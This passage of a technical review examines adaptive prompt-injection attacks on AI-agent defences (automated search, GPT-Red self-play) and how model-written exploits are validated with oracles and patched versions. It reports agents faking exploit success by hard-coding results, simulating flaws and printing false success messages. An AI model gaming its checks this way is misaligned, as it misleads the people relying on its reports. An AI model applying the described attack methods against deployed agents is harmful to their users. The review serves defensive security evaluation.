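- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposed an attack, saw the target's output and a score, and tried again for five rounds. Training then adjusted the model's weights. The model could also read the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
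- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising attempts from a stored pool, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 10.
- **People.** More than 500 participants entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The main automated results were:

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | at least 95% for each |
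| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | at least 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | over 80% and 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the target performed the attacker's task in place of the user's, so it isn't directly comparable to the others. The team also warns against ranking the defences, because it tested them on different benchmarks. But the change from the original results is very large. For example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while attacks found by the search succeeded 96% of the time. The team checked all the attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting errors in the scoring.

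An ordinary attacker might do worse than this search. The search received each filter's confidence score, which a deployed product might not reveal. The team also set no practical limit on computing power, because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computation that would take. Knowledge of the defence can also help an attacker. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different task and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

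Attack success also depended on the target model. On AgentDojo, success rates against the filters and prompt changes were highest for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ranged from 47% to 81% for GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would produce high rates on GPT-5 Mini too. That is plausible, since their search results varied a lot from run to run, but they didn't test it. They also conclude that prompt changes add no robustness, which is hard to reconcile with Spotlighting's 28-point reduction in attack success on GPT-5 Mini.

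The team deliberately left out plan-then-execute defences, in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a new action. In most of the chosen scenarios, this design guaranteed that the attack would fail, however skilled the attacker. An argument based on the design can support a claim about attacks that nobody has tried, provided that the software really enforces the plan. However, the design limits what the agent can do, because many useful tasks require it to read something before it can decide how to act.

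### People and automated search

The competition and the automated search had 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model in common. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while the human participants between them succeeded on all 29. A developer who relied on the search alone would have counted nine of the combinations as secure.

The comparison favored the human participants, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario and only one had to succeed, whereas the search had a single run of up to 800 queries. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Several independent runs of the search would probably have closed part of the gap with the participants as a group.

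Most individual submissions failed. Only about 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini behind the PromptGuard filter. If attempts were independent, a tester who made 50 at that rate would have a 61% chance of finding no successful attack. The pooled result therefore depends heavily on the number of people and attempts, as well as on the skill of the best participants.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, OpenAI's trained generator, GPT-Red, found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. This appears to reverse the ranking of people and machines in Nasr and colleagues' study, but the two studies measured success differently. Wallace and colleagues, who built GPT-Red, compared average success rates, while Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd succeeded. The studies also used different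 generators, targets and scenarios. Both still found that one kind of attacker can fail repeatedly where another succeeds, which matters when interpreting a failed test.

### Attacks that fail because the target no longer works

An agent that refuses every task will also resist every injection. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard, the filter that did best against the search. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking so much of what the agent reads. Losing usefulness doesn't guarantee security, though. The Protect AI filter also reduced task completion to 39%, and the search still succeeded 90% of the time.

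The APEX paper makes a similar criticism of a rival defence, StackOne. Under adaptive attack, StackOne rejected more of the agent's actions, so fewer attacks succeeded but the agent also finished fewer legitimate tasks. APEX had an attack success rate of 0% on two benchmarks while keeping the agent useful, but its developers ran these tests themselves, and the 3/n bound applies to these results too.

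Training can damage an agent in the same way. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) compared models trained to resist prompt injection with undefended ones on 97 agent tasks and 1,000 adversarial prompts. The defended models timed out on 99% of tasks and the undefended ones on 13%. Some defended models refused or produced invalid actions before reading any outside content. Straightforward attacks still got past the defences at high rates, and in some cases the defended models were less secure than the originals.

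### Agents that miss weaknesses people can find

Nasr's team relied on experts to choose and tune its attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model can do that work alone on an older problem, adversarial examples. These are pictures altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet an image classifier labels them wrongly. Researchers have published many defences against them, and other researchers have broken many of those defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the description and code of a defence and asked them to write a program that alters pictures so that the defended classifier mislabels them.

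The benchmark checks each attack by running the defended classifier on the altered pictures and measuring its accuracy, without needing another model to judge the attack. Of the 75 defences, 51 are real implementations from 46 research papers, most with the untidy code typical of research projects. The other 24 come from an online course, where the teachers had rewritten published defences to make them as easy to analyse as possible. The team compares these 24 to the puzzles in capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, which security professionals use for training.

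In March 2025, the strongest agent on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the course versions. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the course set, with 75%, but broke only 13% of the real ones. In the conference version of the paper, published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) give higher scores:

| Agent | Course versions | Real implementations |
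|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

These scores are more than a year old. The team's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with an even earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents would probably do better, but we can't tell how much better from the published figures.

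The other 63% of real defences may still be insecure, because an agent can fail against a defence with known weaknesses. Experts had already published breaks for several defences in the benchmark, and giving the agent the paper that described a break did not significantly raise its success rate.

The course versions implement real defences from the literature, so the agents probably do better on them largely because the code is simpler. The two sets don't contain exactly the same defences, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, an agent that fails on a large, badly documented program may have been unable to work with the code.

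A negative result can also go out of date quickly. The benchmark's best score on real implementations rose from 21% to 37% in about four months, although the defences stayed the same. Part of that rise came from combining several agents, which gives the attacker more attempts, but Claude Opus 4 alone reached 30%.

Agents have since begun to invent attack methods as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents had a library of existing attack algorithms and a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. They developed algorithms that outperformed all 30-plus existing methods in tests of jailbreaking and prompt injection. Some algorithms they had developed on unrelated models also worked against MetaSecAlign. These methods need access to the target's internals, so they don't directly threaten a closed service. But a developer who has tested an open model against every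 published attack may still have missed one that an agent could find.

### A weaker generator attacking a stronger target

Testers often use a small open model that rarely refuses requests to attack a much more capable one. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* suggests that such attacks will probably fail. The experiment, described earlier, used fine-tuning to remove the refusals of 22 open models, then had them attack 29 targets with PAIR, TAP and two other methods. They had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. The success rate fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacking model.

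The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the gap between generator and target as

gap = logit(generator's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line between this gap and the logit of the attack success rate, taking the best of the four attacks for each pair. The median line was

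logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

By this formula, a generator that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, about the level of the strongest one in the experiment, would succeed on 9% of goals against a target that scores 80%. Against the same target, a generator that scores 80% would succeed on 31% of goals, and one that scores 90% would succeed on 65%. A developer who tested the target only with the first generator would get a reassuring figure that might hold only until someone released a better open model.

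The formula is only a rough guide. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their scores predicted, possibly because of heavy safety training. A tester can check a low success rate by trying more capable generators. If the rate climbs, the first generator was too weak. If it stays low, as it did for those Llama models, the low rate is probably due more to the target's own resistance. But the four attacks in the experiment don't cover everything a person might try, so even a consistently low rate applies only to attacks of that kind.

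The researchers also used the line to forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. This forecast treats a person as a generator with a score of 89.8%, but people differ from these generators in ways the score doesn't measure. The researchers acknowledge one such difference, which is that a person who discovers a trick on one goal can reuse it on the next.

A general test score can also miss the effect of specialised training. OpenAI set GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. GPT-Red began its training as a copy of GPT-5.5, so the two started with the same general ability. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then made no further progress, while GPT-Red kept finding successful injections. A tester who had only GPT-5.5 would have recorded that the agent could resist the harder attacks.

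### How GPT-Red and its targets train together

A developer can also train a target on generated attacks to strengthen it. All three defences in Nasr's study that did this failed. Nasr and colleagues think they failed because they trained on fixed or weak attacks, which a model can learn to resist without learning to resist new ones. In research on image classifiers, the training that gave real robustness kept optimising the attacks against the model as it learned, but even this helped mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

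GPT-Red applies this idea to language models through self-play, in which the generator and a group of defending models train at the same time. In each round:

1. The system picks a task, one of the defending models and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. It picks a place in the task where outside text could enter, such as an email or a search result.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack for that place, tests it on the defending model as often as its budget allows, and submits a final version.
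4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for those.
5. The defending model carries on with its task after reading the submitted attack.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defending model earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defending model is rewarded for finishing the user's task so that it doesn't become useless while learning to resist attacks, a problem Li and Zhao found. For jailbreaks, the rewards instead depend on a rubric that measures how close the defending model's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. GPT-Red is rewarded for raising that score, and the defending model for lowering it.

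As the defending models learn to resist one type of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. Wallace and colleagues saw its success rate dip and recover repeatedly during training. Simple attempts to override the target's instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks, such as imitating the target's own reasoning, appeared later. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models.

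A smaller controlled experiment gives the clearest evidence that self-play itself helps. The team trained defending models against three attackers: a language model that followed written instructions, the same kind of model that could also test its attacks, and a generator that learned through self-play. On direct prompt injections not used in training, the defender trained against the self-play generator improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

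### Results close to the training attacks

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. The largest measured gains are on similar attacks. On a set of attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's own direct injections now succeed on only 0.05% of attempts (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026). It also reports that GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures on a direct-injection benchmark as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026).

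Wallace's team also ran harder tests. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by their average success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also withheld one dataset from each main area of use, along with all tasks in which the agent writes software. GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% on all the withheld tests, with a high of 89%. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, even though it could test and revise its attacks.

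This model's failure rate could therefore be 0.05%, about 4%, or anywhere from 11% to nearly 50%, depending on the test. The highest figures overstate the risk from a typical injection because the team selected attacks that had worked before. Some apparent failures are also due to ambiguous tasks or grading errors. The lowest figure comes from the kind of attack that GPT-5.6 had the most opportunity to learn.

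The Decoder reports that stronger injections still succeed 3.8% of the time, which matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of success after 18 attempts and a 98% chance after 100. The real figures could be lower, because every attempt may fail in some scenarios and because OpenAI ran this test without the additional protections used in its products.

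### Whether the gain extends to human attacks

GPT-5.6 also did well on human-written attacks. It resisted every attack in the 2025 competition dataset and did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, an older set of attacks that people wrote while playing an online game.

The competition attacks were fixed texts that nobody had adapted to GPT-5.6, and many of them may have been easy to resist. According to The Decoder, human red teamers succeeded in only 13% of the competition scenarios, where the target was GPT-5.1. If the dataset contains largely the same attacks, GPT-5.1 already resisted most of them, and the improvement to 100% is much smaller than the improvement on imitated reasoning. Fixed attacks also had a success rate of only 2% against MetaSecAlign before Nasr's search raised it to 96%.

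There are two reasons to expect GPT-5.6 to hold up better than MetaSecAlign did. Its training attacks were far stronger and more varied, and it has already faced one adaptive attacker, GPT-Red, in scenarios outside its training. However, GPT-Red also generated those training attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe adding a set of GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training, which may be less demanding than full self-play against an opponent that adapts to GPT-5.6 throughout.

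It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 is several versions newer than GPT-5.1 and probably differs in many other ways. The controlled experiment supports the method on a smaller model, but the published comparison doesn't include a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, so the model doesn't seem to have improved simply by doing less.

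OpenAI built the generator, trained the target and ran all of these tests, and the news reports repeat its figures. Outside researchers can't rerun the GPT-Red tests because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. In its GPT-5.6 documentation, OpenAI says that external testers and human experts also looked for gaps in the model's safeguards, and that it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work across many harmful requests. We can't put those hours into the 3/n formula, because they aren't a count of independent attempts.

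On this evidence, the training probably carries over to human-written injections of the kinds used in 2025. These tests don't show whether it carries over to attacks by people who adapt to the new model. To find out, an outside team would need to query GPT-5.6 freely, using both human attackers and a search method that played no part in its training.

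## When an LLM writes an exploit, does it prove a vulnerability?

An exploit should be easier to judge than a chatbot's reply because anyone can run it and see what happens. But the coding agent that wrote the exploit usually also wrote the code that reports whether it worked.

### What a proof of concept has to show

Suppose someone claims that a malicious archive can make an unpacking program write a file outside the folder the user chose. A PoC for this claim has to show that the attacker controls the input, here the archive, and that the input enters by a route the real program offers, such as its normal "extract" function. It also has to show that the input reaches the faulty code and causes a security effect, which here is a file in a place where the attacker shouldn't be able to put one. Security researchers call the point where the input enters the *source* and the sensitive operation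 it reaches the *sink*.

Proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) often fail to run even when the flaw is real. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight participants try to reproduce 150 known vulnerabilities from published PoC reports. Using the reports alone, they reproduced only 42 (28%), mostly because the right environment was hard to set up or the report omitted essential information. They reproduced 78.7% when they combined several sources and used a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors. A PoC's failure on someone else's computer is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is made up.

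### Runs that passed and missed the flaw

The opposite error is a PoC that runs without failing but doesn't prove the vulnerability. *PoC-Gym* measured how often this happens on 20 CVEs in Java projects. It gave coding agents the source code of the vulnerable version, a description of the flaw and a success condition that another language model had derived from the description. For one command-injection flaw, success meant making the target run a harmless command that creates an empty file. The agent had up to ten attempts to write a program that compiled, finished without an error and printed an agreed marker. It was instructed to print the marker only after checking for the effect.

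In one of two set-ups, the agents also received a suspected path from source to sink, which a scanner had found by examining the code without running it. In that set-up, the program also had to reach the sink on that path.

The team replayed every program that passed these checks and recorded which lines of code ran. They compared those lines with the location of the flaw, which the benchmark's curators had worked out from the official fix. Of 338 runs, 116 passed the runtime checks, but 51 of those (44%) never executed the vulnerable code. The remaining 65 covered 12 of the 20 CVEs.

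The table shows how many of the 20 CVEs each model appeared to exploit, and in how many its program reached the flaw. When the agents received paths, they had up to five per CVE, and one success was enough to count that CVE.

| Model | Passed, no path | Reached flaw, no path | Passed, with path | Reached flaw, with path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
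| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Without a path, the small open model gpt-oss-20b had the most apparent successes but the fewest that reached the flaw. Anyone who relied on the runtime checks would have rated it as good as the other two models.

Across all three models, 30 of the 52 apparent successes (58%) missed the flaw without a path, compared with 21 of 64 (33%) with one. The path probably helped, but it changed both the agents' instructions and the test they had to pass, so the team doesn't attribute the whole improvement to better guidance.

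The added test was also fallible, because the scanner could mark the wrong sink. *PoC-Gym* prints one path whose sink is a line that logs a warning about SQL injection. A program that reaches this line may show only that the target detected something suspicious.

### Five ways to pass without an exploit

The team read the programs that had passed but missed the flaw, and found five recurring faults in how the agents wrote them.

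Some agents *hard-coded the outcome*. For a flaw in Apache Dubbo, a framework that connects software services, one program defined its own scripting component instead of using Dubbo's scripting code. That component returned fixed values and carried out the supposed attack itself.

Others *simulated the vulnerability*. For a flaw in the archive library plexus-archiver, an agent wrote its own extraction routine without any safety check and then attacked that routine. The result shows only that the agent's routine was unsafe, so it is not evidence about the library.

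A third fault was *bad validation*. Another program for the Dubbo flaw printed a success message if it found a test file, then printed a second one whether or not the file existed.

*Ordinary use presented as an attack* is harder to spot because the target's code runs and produces the expected effect. For example, the library plexus-utils mishandles quotation marks, so an attacker can insert a command into text that should be harmless. One agent instead used legitimate arguments to ask the library to create the expected file. The file appeared, but it would also have appeared if the library had no flaw.

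In *brute-force calling*, the agent stopped trying to understand the flaw. One program listed all the methods of a class, picked those with names such as "unpack" or "extract", and called them with many combinations of arguments.

Some false successes began before the agent wrote any code. The success condition for the plexus-archiver flaw described path traversal in general but not the specific fault in this library, which may be why the agent simulated a generic version. For another archive flaw, the scanner's path went through code for a different file format, so the agent studied the wrong functions.

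### Why reaching the code is not enough

The 65 remaining programs aren't all proven exploits either. The team's final check only established that some line of the vulnerable method ran, and a harmless call to that method would also pass. Since the team read only the programs that missed the flaw, any program that made only harmless calls to the method would still be among the 65.

The check could also miss real exploits. The curators marked code based on the fix, so a program might exploit the flaw through code they hadn't marked. But a full check would probably lower the figure of 65, because reaching a method is much easier than exploiting it.

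All three models date from 2025, and the team expects newer ones to do better, so the 44% is weak evidence of how often a current agent's apparent successes are false. The underlying weakness remains with any model, though, as long as the agent writes its own success message.

### A separate validator for each type of flaw

One remedy is to check the exploit's success independently of the agent. *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2026) does this for packages from npm, the main collection of shared JavaScript code, using a fixed validator for each of five types of flaw. For command injection, the exploit must make a specific harmless program run. For path traversal, it must access a file called flag.txt in a directory above the current one. For flaws that let an attacker tie up a server with slow text matching, a single matching operation must take more than 1.5 seconds.

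An agent could cause some of these events without using the flaw, so the system also looks for shortcuts. It rejects exploits that directly set the value or call the function that is supposed to show success. It also checks that the vulnerable function is on the call stack, the list of functions active when the event occurs. Without this check, an agent could write its own slow matching rule and time that instead. A language model then compares the exploit with the vulnerability report. Finally, one of the researchers read each exploit that passed and labelled the false positives using written criteria.

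With GPT-5-mini, PoCGen produced working exploits for an average of 395 of 560 known flaws (71%) over three runs. A general coding agent with the same model and the same reports succeeded on 28 of 100. Simsek and colleagues also submitted six of PoCGen's exploits for entries in GitHub's public vulnerability database that had none, and five were accepted.

A strict validator can also reject real flaws. Simsek and colleagues argue that theirs has no false negatives by definition, because an exploit that doesn't cause the required event doesn't count, but this definition overlooks cases where the validator itself prevents the event. One of their own failures involves the package gitblame, which does let an attacker inject a command, and the benchmark includes a working exploit for it. But the validator's test program has slashes in its path, and gitblame splits its input at slashes before using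 it, so no exploit for this package can pass.

One exploit that passed validation targets a path-traversal flaw in tar-fs, a popular package for unpacking archives. The program, as printed, tells tar-fs to unpack an archive containing flag.txt into the root directory of the disk. The file lands there, above the current directory, as the validator requires, but that is also where the program asked tar-fs to put it. Simsek and colleagues present this exploit as valid, yet it looks much like the ordinary use that the *PoC-Gym* team found. Running it on a corrected version of tar-fs would help show whether it depends on the flaw.

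### Running the exploit on a patched version

An exploit that depends on a flaw should work on the vulnerable version of a program and fail on one where the developers have fixed only that flaw. A simulated vulnerability behaves the same on both versions because it never uses the target's code. Ordinary use of the program will usually work on both as well.

| Vulnerable version | Patched version | Likely explanation |
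|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | the exploit uses the flaw, or the patch broke something else it needs |
| succeeds | succeeds | an artefact, a different flaw, or an incomplete patch |
| fails | fails | no evidence of an exploit |
| fails | succeeds | an error in the set-up, or a flaw that the patch introduced |

The alternatives in the table do occur. In 2026, a flaw in GNU InetUtils telnetd, a remote-login program, let outsiders take full control of a machine without a password. Four weeks later, a second CVE described a way around the fix. An exploit that used this bypass would succeed on both the original and patched versions and still demonstrate a real vulnerability. An exploit may also fail on the patched version for a reason unrelated to security, such as a renamed function. Reading the error message from the patched version helps identify such cases.

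Each problem in *PoC-Gym* comes with the patched version of the project, but the pipeline runs candidate exploits only on the vulnerable version. A newly discovered flaw has no patched version. A tester can write a small fix and run the exploit on the fixed code, but the test then depends on whether the tester has understood the flaw.

*SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks reports of flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money. A language model writes an exploit, then chooses an action to perform and a value to watch, such as the identity of the contract's owner. The system records the value before and after the attack. If it changed, the model decides whether the change supports the report. The check is part oracle and part judge, because the change is observable but a model chooses what to observe and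 interprets the result. The paper used patched programs to measure how often the system raises false alarms.

The models sometimes replaced the function under test with a vulnerable version of their own and attacked that, so the system removes such replacements before it runs the exploit.

Experts upheld 117 of 119 confirmations on one benchmark of contracts with known flaws and 365 of 370 on another, more than 98% on each. Nearly every report in those benchmarks described a real flaw, so there were few chances for a false alarm. Chen and colleagues therefore had experts repair 239 contracts while leaving the original reports unchanged. The models still wrote exploits that ran without errors on 121 of the repaired contracts, but the comparison of values rejected all but two, for a false positive rate of about 1% across all 239.

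The system did worse on unverified findings from automatic scanners, which are closer to what a security team has to sort through. It confirmed 236 of 545 findings on 114 recently published contracts. Experts checked a sample of 85 confirmations and upheld 64 (75%). On the scanners' findings for the two benchmarks, they upheld 76% and 80%.

Some decline is to be expected, because precision falls when fewer of the reports are true. But that can't explain all of it. With a false positive rate of 1%, the 545 findings would have produced at most five or six false confirmations. If the experts' samples are representative, about 58 of the 236 confirmations were false, and about 301 of the 309 rejections were correct. The false positive rate is then

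58 / (58 + 301) ≈ 16%.

The patched contracts were evidently an easier test, perhaps partly because of the quality of the reports. The scanner with the shortest reports had 20 false confirmations in the sample, 14 of them because the model misread a terse description. A false positive rate measured on reports from one source may therefore greatly underestimate the rate for another.

Running exploits can also expose errors in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues found at least 14 mislabeled entries. In one, the supposed attack required a day to pass between two readings of the clock, but the contract took both readings at the same moment.

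### What a crash shows

For programs in languages such as C, the usual oracle is a memory-error detector, or sanitizer. It adds checks that make the program crash as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The crash report gives the location and type of the error. An agent can't satisfy such a check just by claiming that an exploit works, and a crash in the target's own code is good evidence of a bug there.

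A crash is stronger evidence that a bug exists than that an attacker can use it. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *proof of vulnerability*, which shows that code violates a security property when tested in isolation, from a *proof of exploitability*, which shows that an attacker gains a new capability on a deployed system. The test program that causes a crash may have privileges that no attacker has, or may pass values that the rest of the software never would. Other protections on the machine may block the attack, and an error that reads one byte too many may be useless on its own.

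A clean run doesn't show that the program is safe either. The telnetd flaw involved no memory error, so a sanitizer would have reported nothing while an intruder logged in as administrator.

The Antiproof team scanned 50 widely used open-source projects with static detectors, which flagged 17,574 candidate vulnerabilities. Agents produced accepted proofs of vulnerability for 1,212 of them, using sanitizers for memory errors and added assertions for other flaws. Only 510 of those led to accepted proofs of exploitability. In the operating system FreeBSD, 3 of 180 proven vulnerabilities were also proven exploitable, compared with none of 36 in the emulator QEMU and 49 of 56 in vLLM, which serves language models.

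Some of the other 702 flaws may be harmful. An exploit may need a combination of flaws that the model fails to find, or the model may refuse to write the attack. Shakevsky and colleagues point out that a rejected proof shows only that one attempt failed.

### Challenges that a model can't solve by pretending

Antiproof's check for exploitability borrows from capture-the-flag contests, in which a player proves a break-in by producing a secret that only an intruder could obtain. To test whether an agent can run code on the target, the oracle works as follows:

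1. It generates a random secret and places a script on the target. If anything runs the script, the script writes the secret to a particular file.
2. The agent, which works in a separate container, attacks the target over the network.
3. The oracle inspects the file and accepts the exploit only if the file contains the secret.

An agent cannot pass this test by printing a success message or attacking a simulation, because neither puts the secret in the right place. The other tests also rely on a secret. To prove that it can read files, the agent must return a secret stored on the target. To prove that it can make the server send requests on its behalf, it must make the target deliver a secret to a listener, rather than delivering it itself. Because one such oracle can check many kinds of flaw, people can review a few oracles carefully instead of reviewing every exploit.

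The test environment is then the weak point. A language model infers from the documentation how people normally deploy the software, and an agent builds the system to match. If the agent turns on an unusual option, the exploit may work in the test and almost nowhere else, so the team reviews the environments by hand. The test for denial of service is also less specific, because it uses no secret and only checks whether the target has crashed or stopped responding.

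*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to web applications. The attacking agent runs on one machine, while the target and the oracle run on another. Network rules stop the agent from contacting the oracle's listeners, so a connection to a listener can only have come from the target. The oracle detects eight effects, such as reading a planted file, changing a database record or gaining an administrator's session.

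One of the printed exploits shows why this separation is useful. The script reports success for any reply that doesn't contain one particular error message, including an unrelated error. This is the same kind of bad validation described in *PoC-Gym*. The exploit is credible only because the oracle's listener received a connection from the target.

Oke and colleagues tested the system on 25 real applications with known flaws. It produced verified exploits for 10 of them when the agents received the public advisory, which named the type of flaw and the affected component. It succeeded on 3 when they received a scanner's findings instead, and on 4 when they received neither. The team ran each condition only once per target, so the difference between 3 and 4 is not meaningful, but the advisory clearly helped. In one case without an advisory, the agent found the vulnerable code and then dismissed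 it, apparently because a protection elsewhere in the program seemed to cover it too.

This kind of oracle shows that an effect occurred but not which flaw caused it. An agent trying to prove one CVE might read the secret file through a different flaw. To guard against this, Oke and colleagues also check that the successful request matches the CVE's endpoint, attack type and login requirements. If the agent is looking for any flaw, it doesn't matter which one caused the effect.

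Even when an exploit's effect is verified, it proves a vulnerability only if a realistic attacker could produce it. In the team's case study, a flaw in rConfig, a network-management program, lets a logged-in user download files from outside the permitted folder. The exploit works, but it logs in with an administrator's username and password, so it shows only what an administrator can do. Someone would have to repeat it with an ordinary account to show that an ordinary user could do the same.

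### When agents report their own success

Oke and colleagues also tested agents without an oracle, so that each agent had to decide for itself whether its exploit had worked. They used a set of synthetic web pages with known labels and three models, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5. A simple agent's claims of success were correct 19% of the time, compared with 42% for a system that planned and tested several lines of attack.

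The agents had started from scanners' lists in which about half the flagged items were real flaws, so asking the agents whether they had succeeded added little. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since an agent can be wrong about its exploit even when the flaw exists. Oke and colleagues say the agents made false claims because they relied on their own reasoning about an effect they couldn't observe.

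They contrast these results with a precision of 100% for the system with the oracle, which they describe as true "by construction" because the system reports only what the oracle accepts. That figure shows that the agent can no longer overrule the check, but it doesn't measure how often the oracle is wrong. Their manual inspection of every exploit for the 25 real applications is better evidence of that.

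*AnyPoC* (2026) uses a second agent to check the first. The checker copies the PoC into a fresh workspace, runs it again and collects its own evidence, which it is told to trust over the first agent's claims. It also rejects exploits that rely on impractical settings. The fresh run exposes invented output and leftover files, which could mislead someone who read only the first agent's log. But the checker is still a language model interpreting the results, so it could accept a convincing simulation that also works when rerun.

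### Exploits recalled from training data

A model's training data may include a CVE and even a working exploit for it. If the model reproduces that exploit and it passes a sound test, the flaw is still real. Recall matters when the result is meant to show how well the model would do on unpublished flaws. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that the common public benchmarks are probably in the training data of models that work with code, so a high score may reflect recall.

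Researchers have tried several ways to rule out memorisation. The simplest is to give the model only a CVE number and ask for the exploit. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, tested this way, wrote exploits for the wrong software and the wrong type of flaw. The paper concludes that memory had a negligible influence. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that can't connect a CVE number to an exploit might still recognise the vulnerable code when given it.

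*AgentXploit* (2026) tries to keep the model from recognizing the code by removing names, comments and original file paths while leaving the flaw in place. The team also required the exploit to work in a running copy of the target, so reciting a CVE description would not be enough. They still don't claim that their test is free of contamination, because a model may remember a general attack pattern that survives these changes. Comparing two systems that use the same model doesn't solve the problem either, since one may draw more on that memory than the other. This weakens an argument in *PoCGen*, where Simsek and colleagues reasoned that if memory explained their success, the simpler agent with the same model should have done about as well.

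A stronger test of whether a model is recalling published exploits is to compare its results on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff. *PentestEval* (2025) makes this comparison, and includes undisclosed flaws in the second group. Simsek and colleagues ran PoCGen on 126 flaws reported after GPT-5-mini's cutoff and obtained exploits for 76 (60%), compared with 71% on the older benchmark. Chance alone would be somewhat unlikely to produce this gap, but the two sets of flaws also differ in other ways, so memory may not be the cause. The 60% success rate on new reports shows that the system doesn't depend mainly on recalling published exploits.

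Even when a vulnerability was disclosed after a model's training cutoff, the model may recall some of the vulnerable source code, which may have been public for years. Oke and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their 25 applications. Their paper also contradicts itself on the dates, saying in two places that the CVEs appeared after the models' training cutoffs and in another that the team chose models whose cutoffs came after the CVEs.

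### Results from newer models

The best way to guard against recall is to use flaws that nobody has reported. The Antiproof scan, which used recent models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, found unreported flaws in several well-known projects. By the time of the paper, the team had received 12 CVE numbers, including some for flaws that let an attacker run code on systems that train or serve language models, such as Ray, SGLang and vLLM. It had also found three flaws before other people's CVEs for them became public. These are the clearest cases here of model-written exploits leading to outside recognition of new vulnerabilities, although a CVE number doesn't always mean that someone outside the team has rerun the exploit.

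The precision of the 510 accepted exploits is less clear. The team selected 100 for manual review and disclosure, but the paper doesn't report how many the review confirmed. The 12 CVEs from those 100 can't be used to estimate precision, because disclosure was still under way.

The same paper reports that Antiproof, using GPT-5.5, found 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 39 without Antiproof's detectors. These figures count reports that matched a known flaw, so they don't measure how many vulnerabilities Antiproof exploited.

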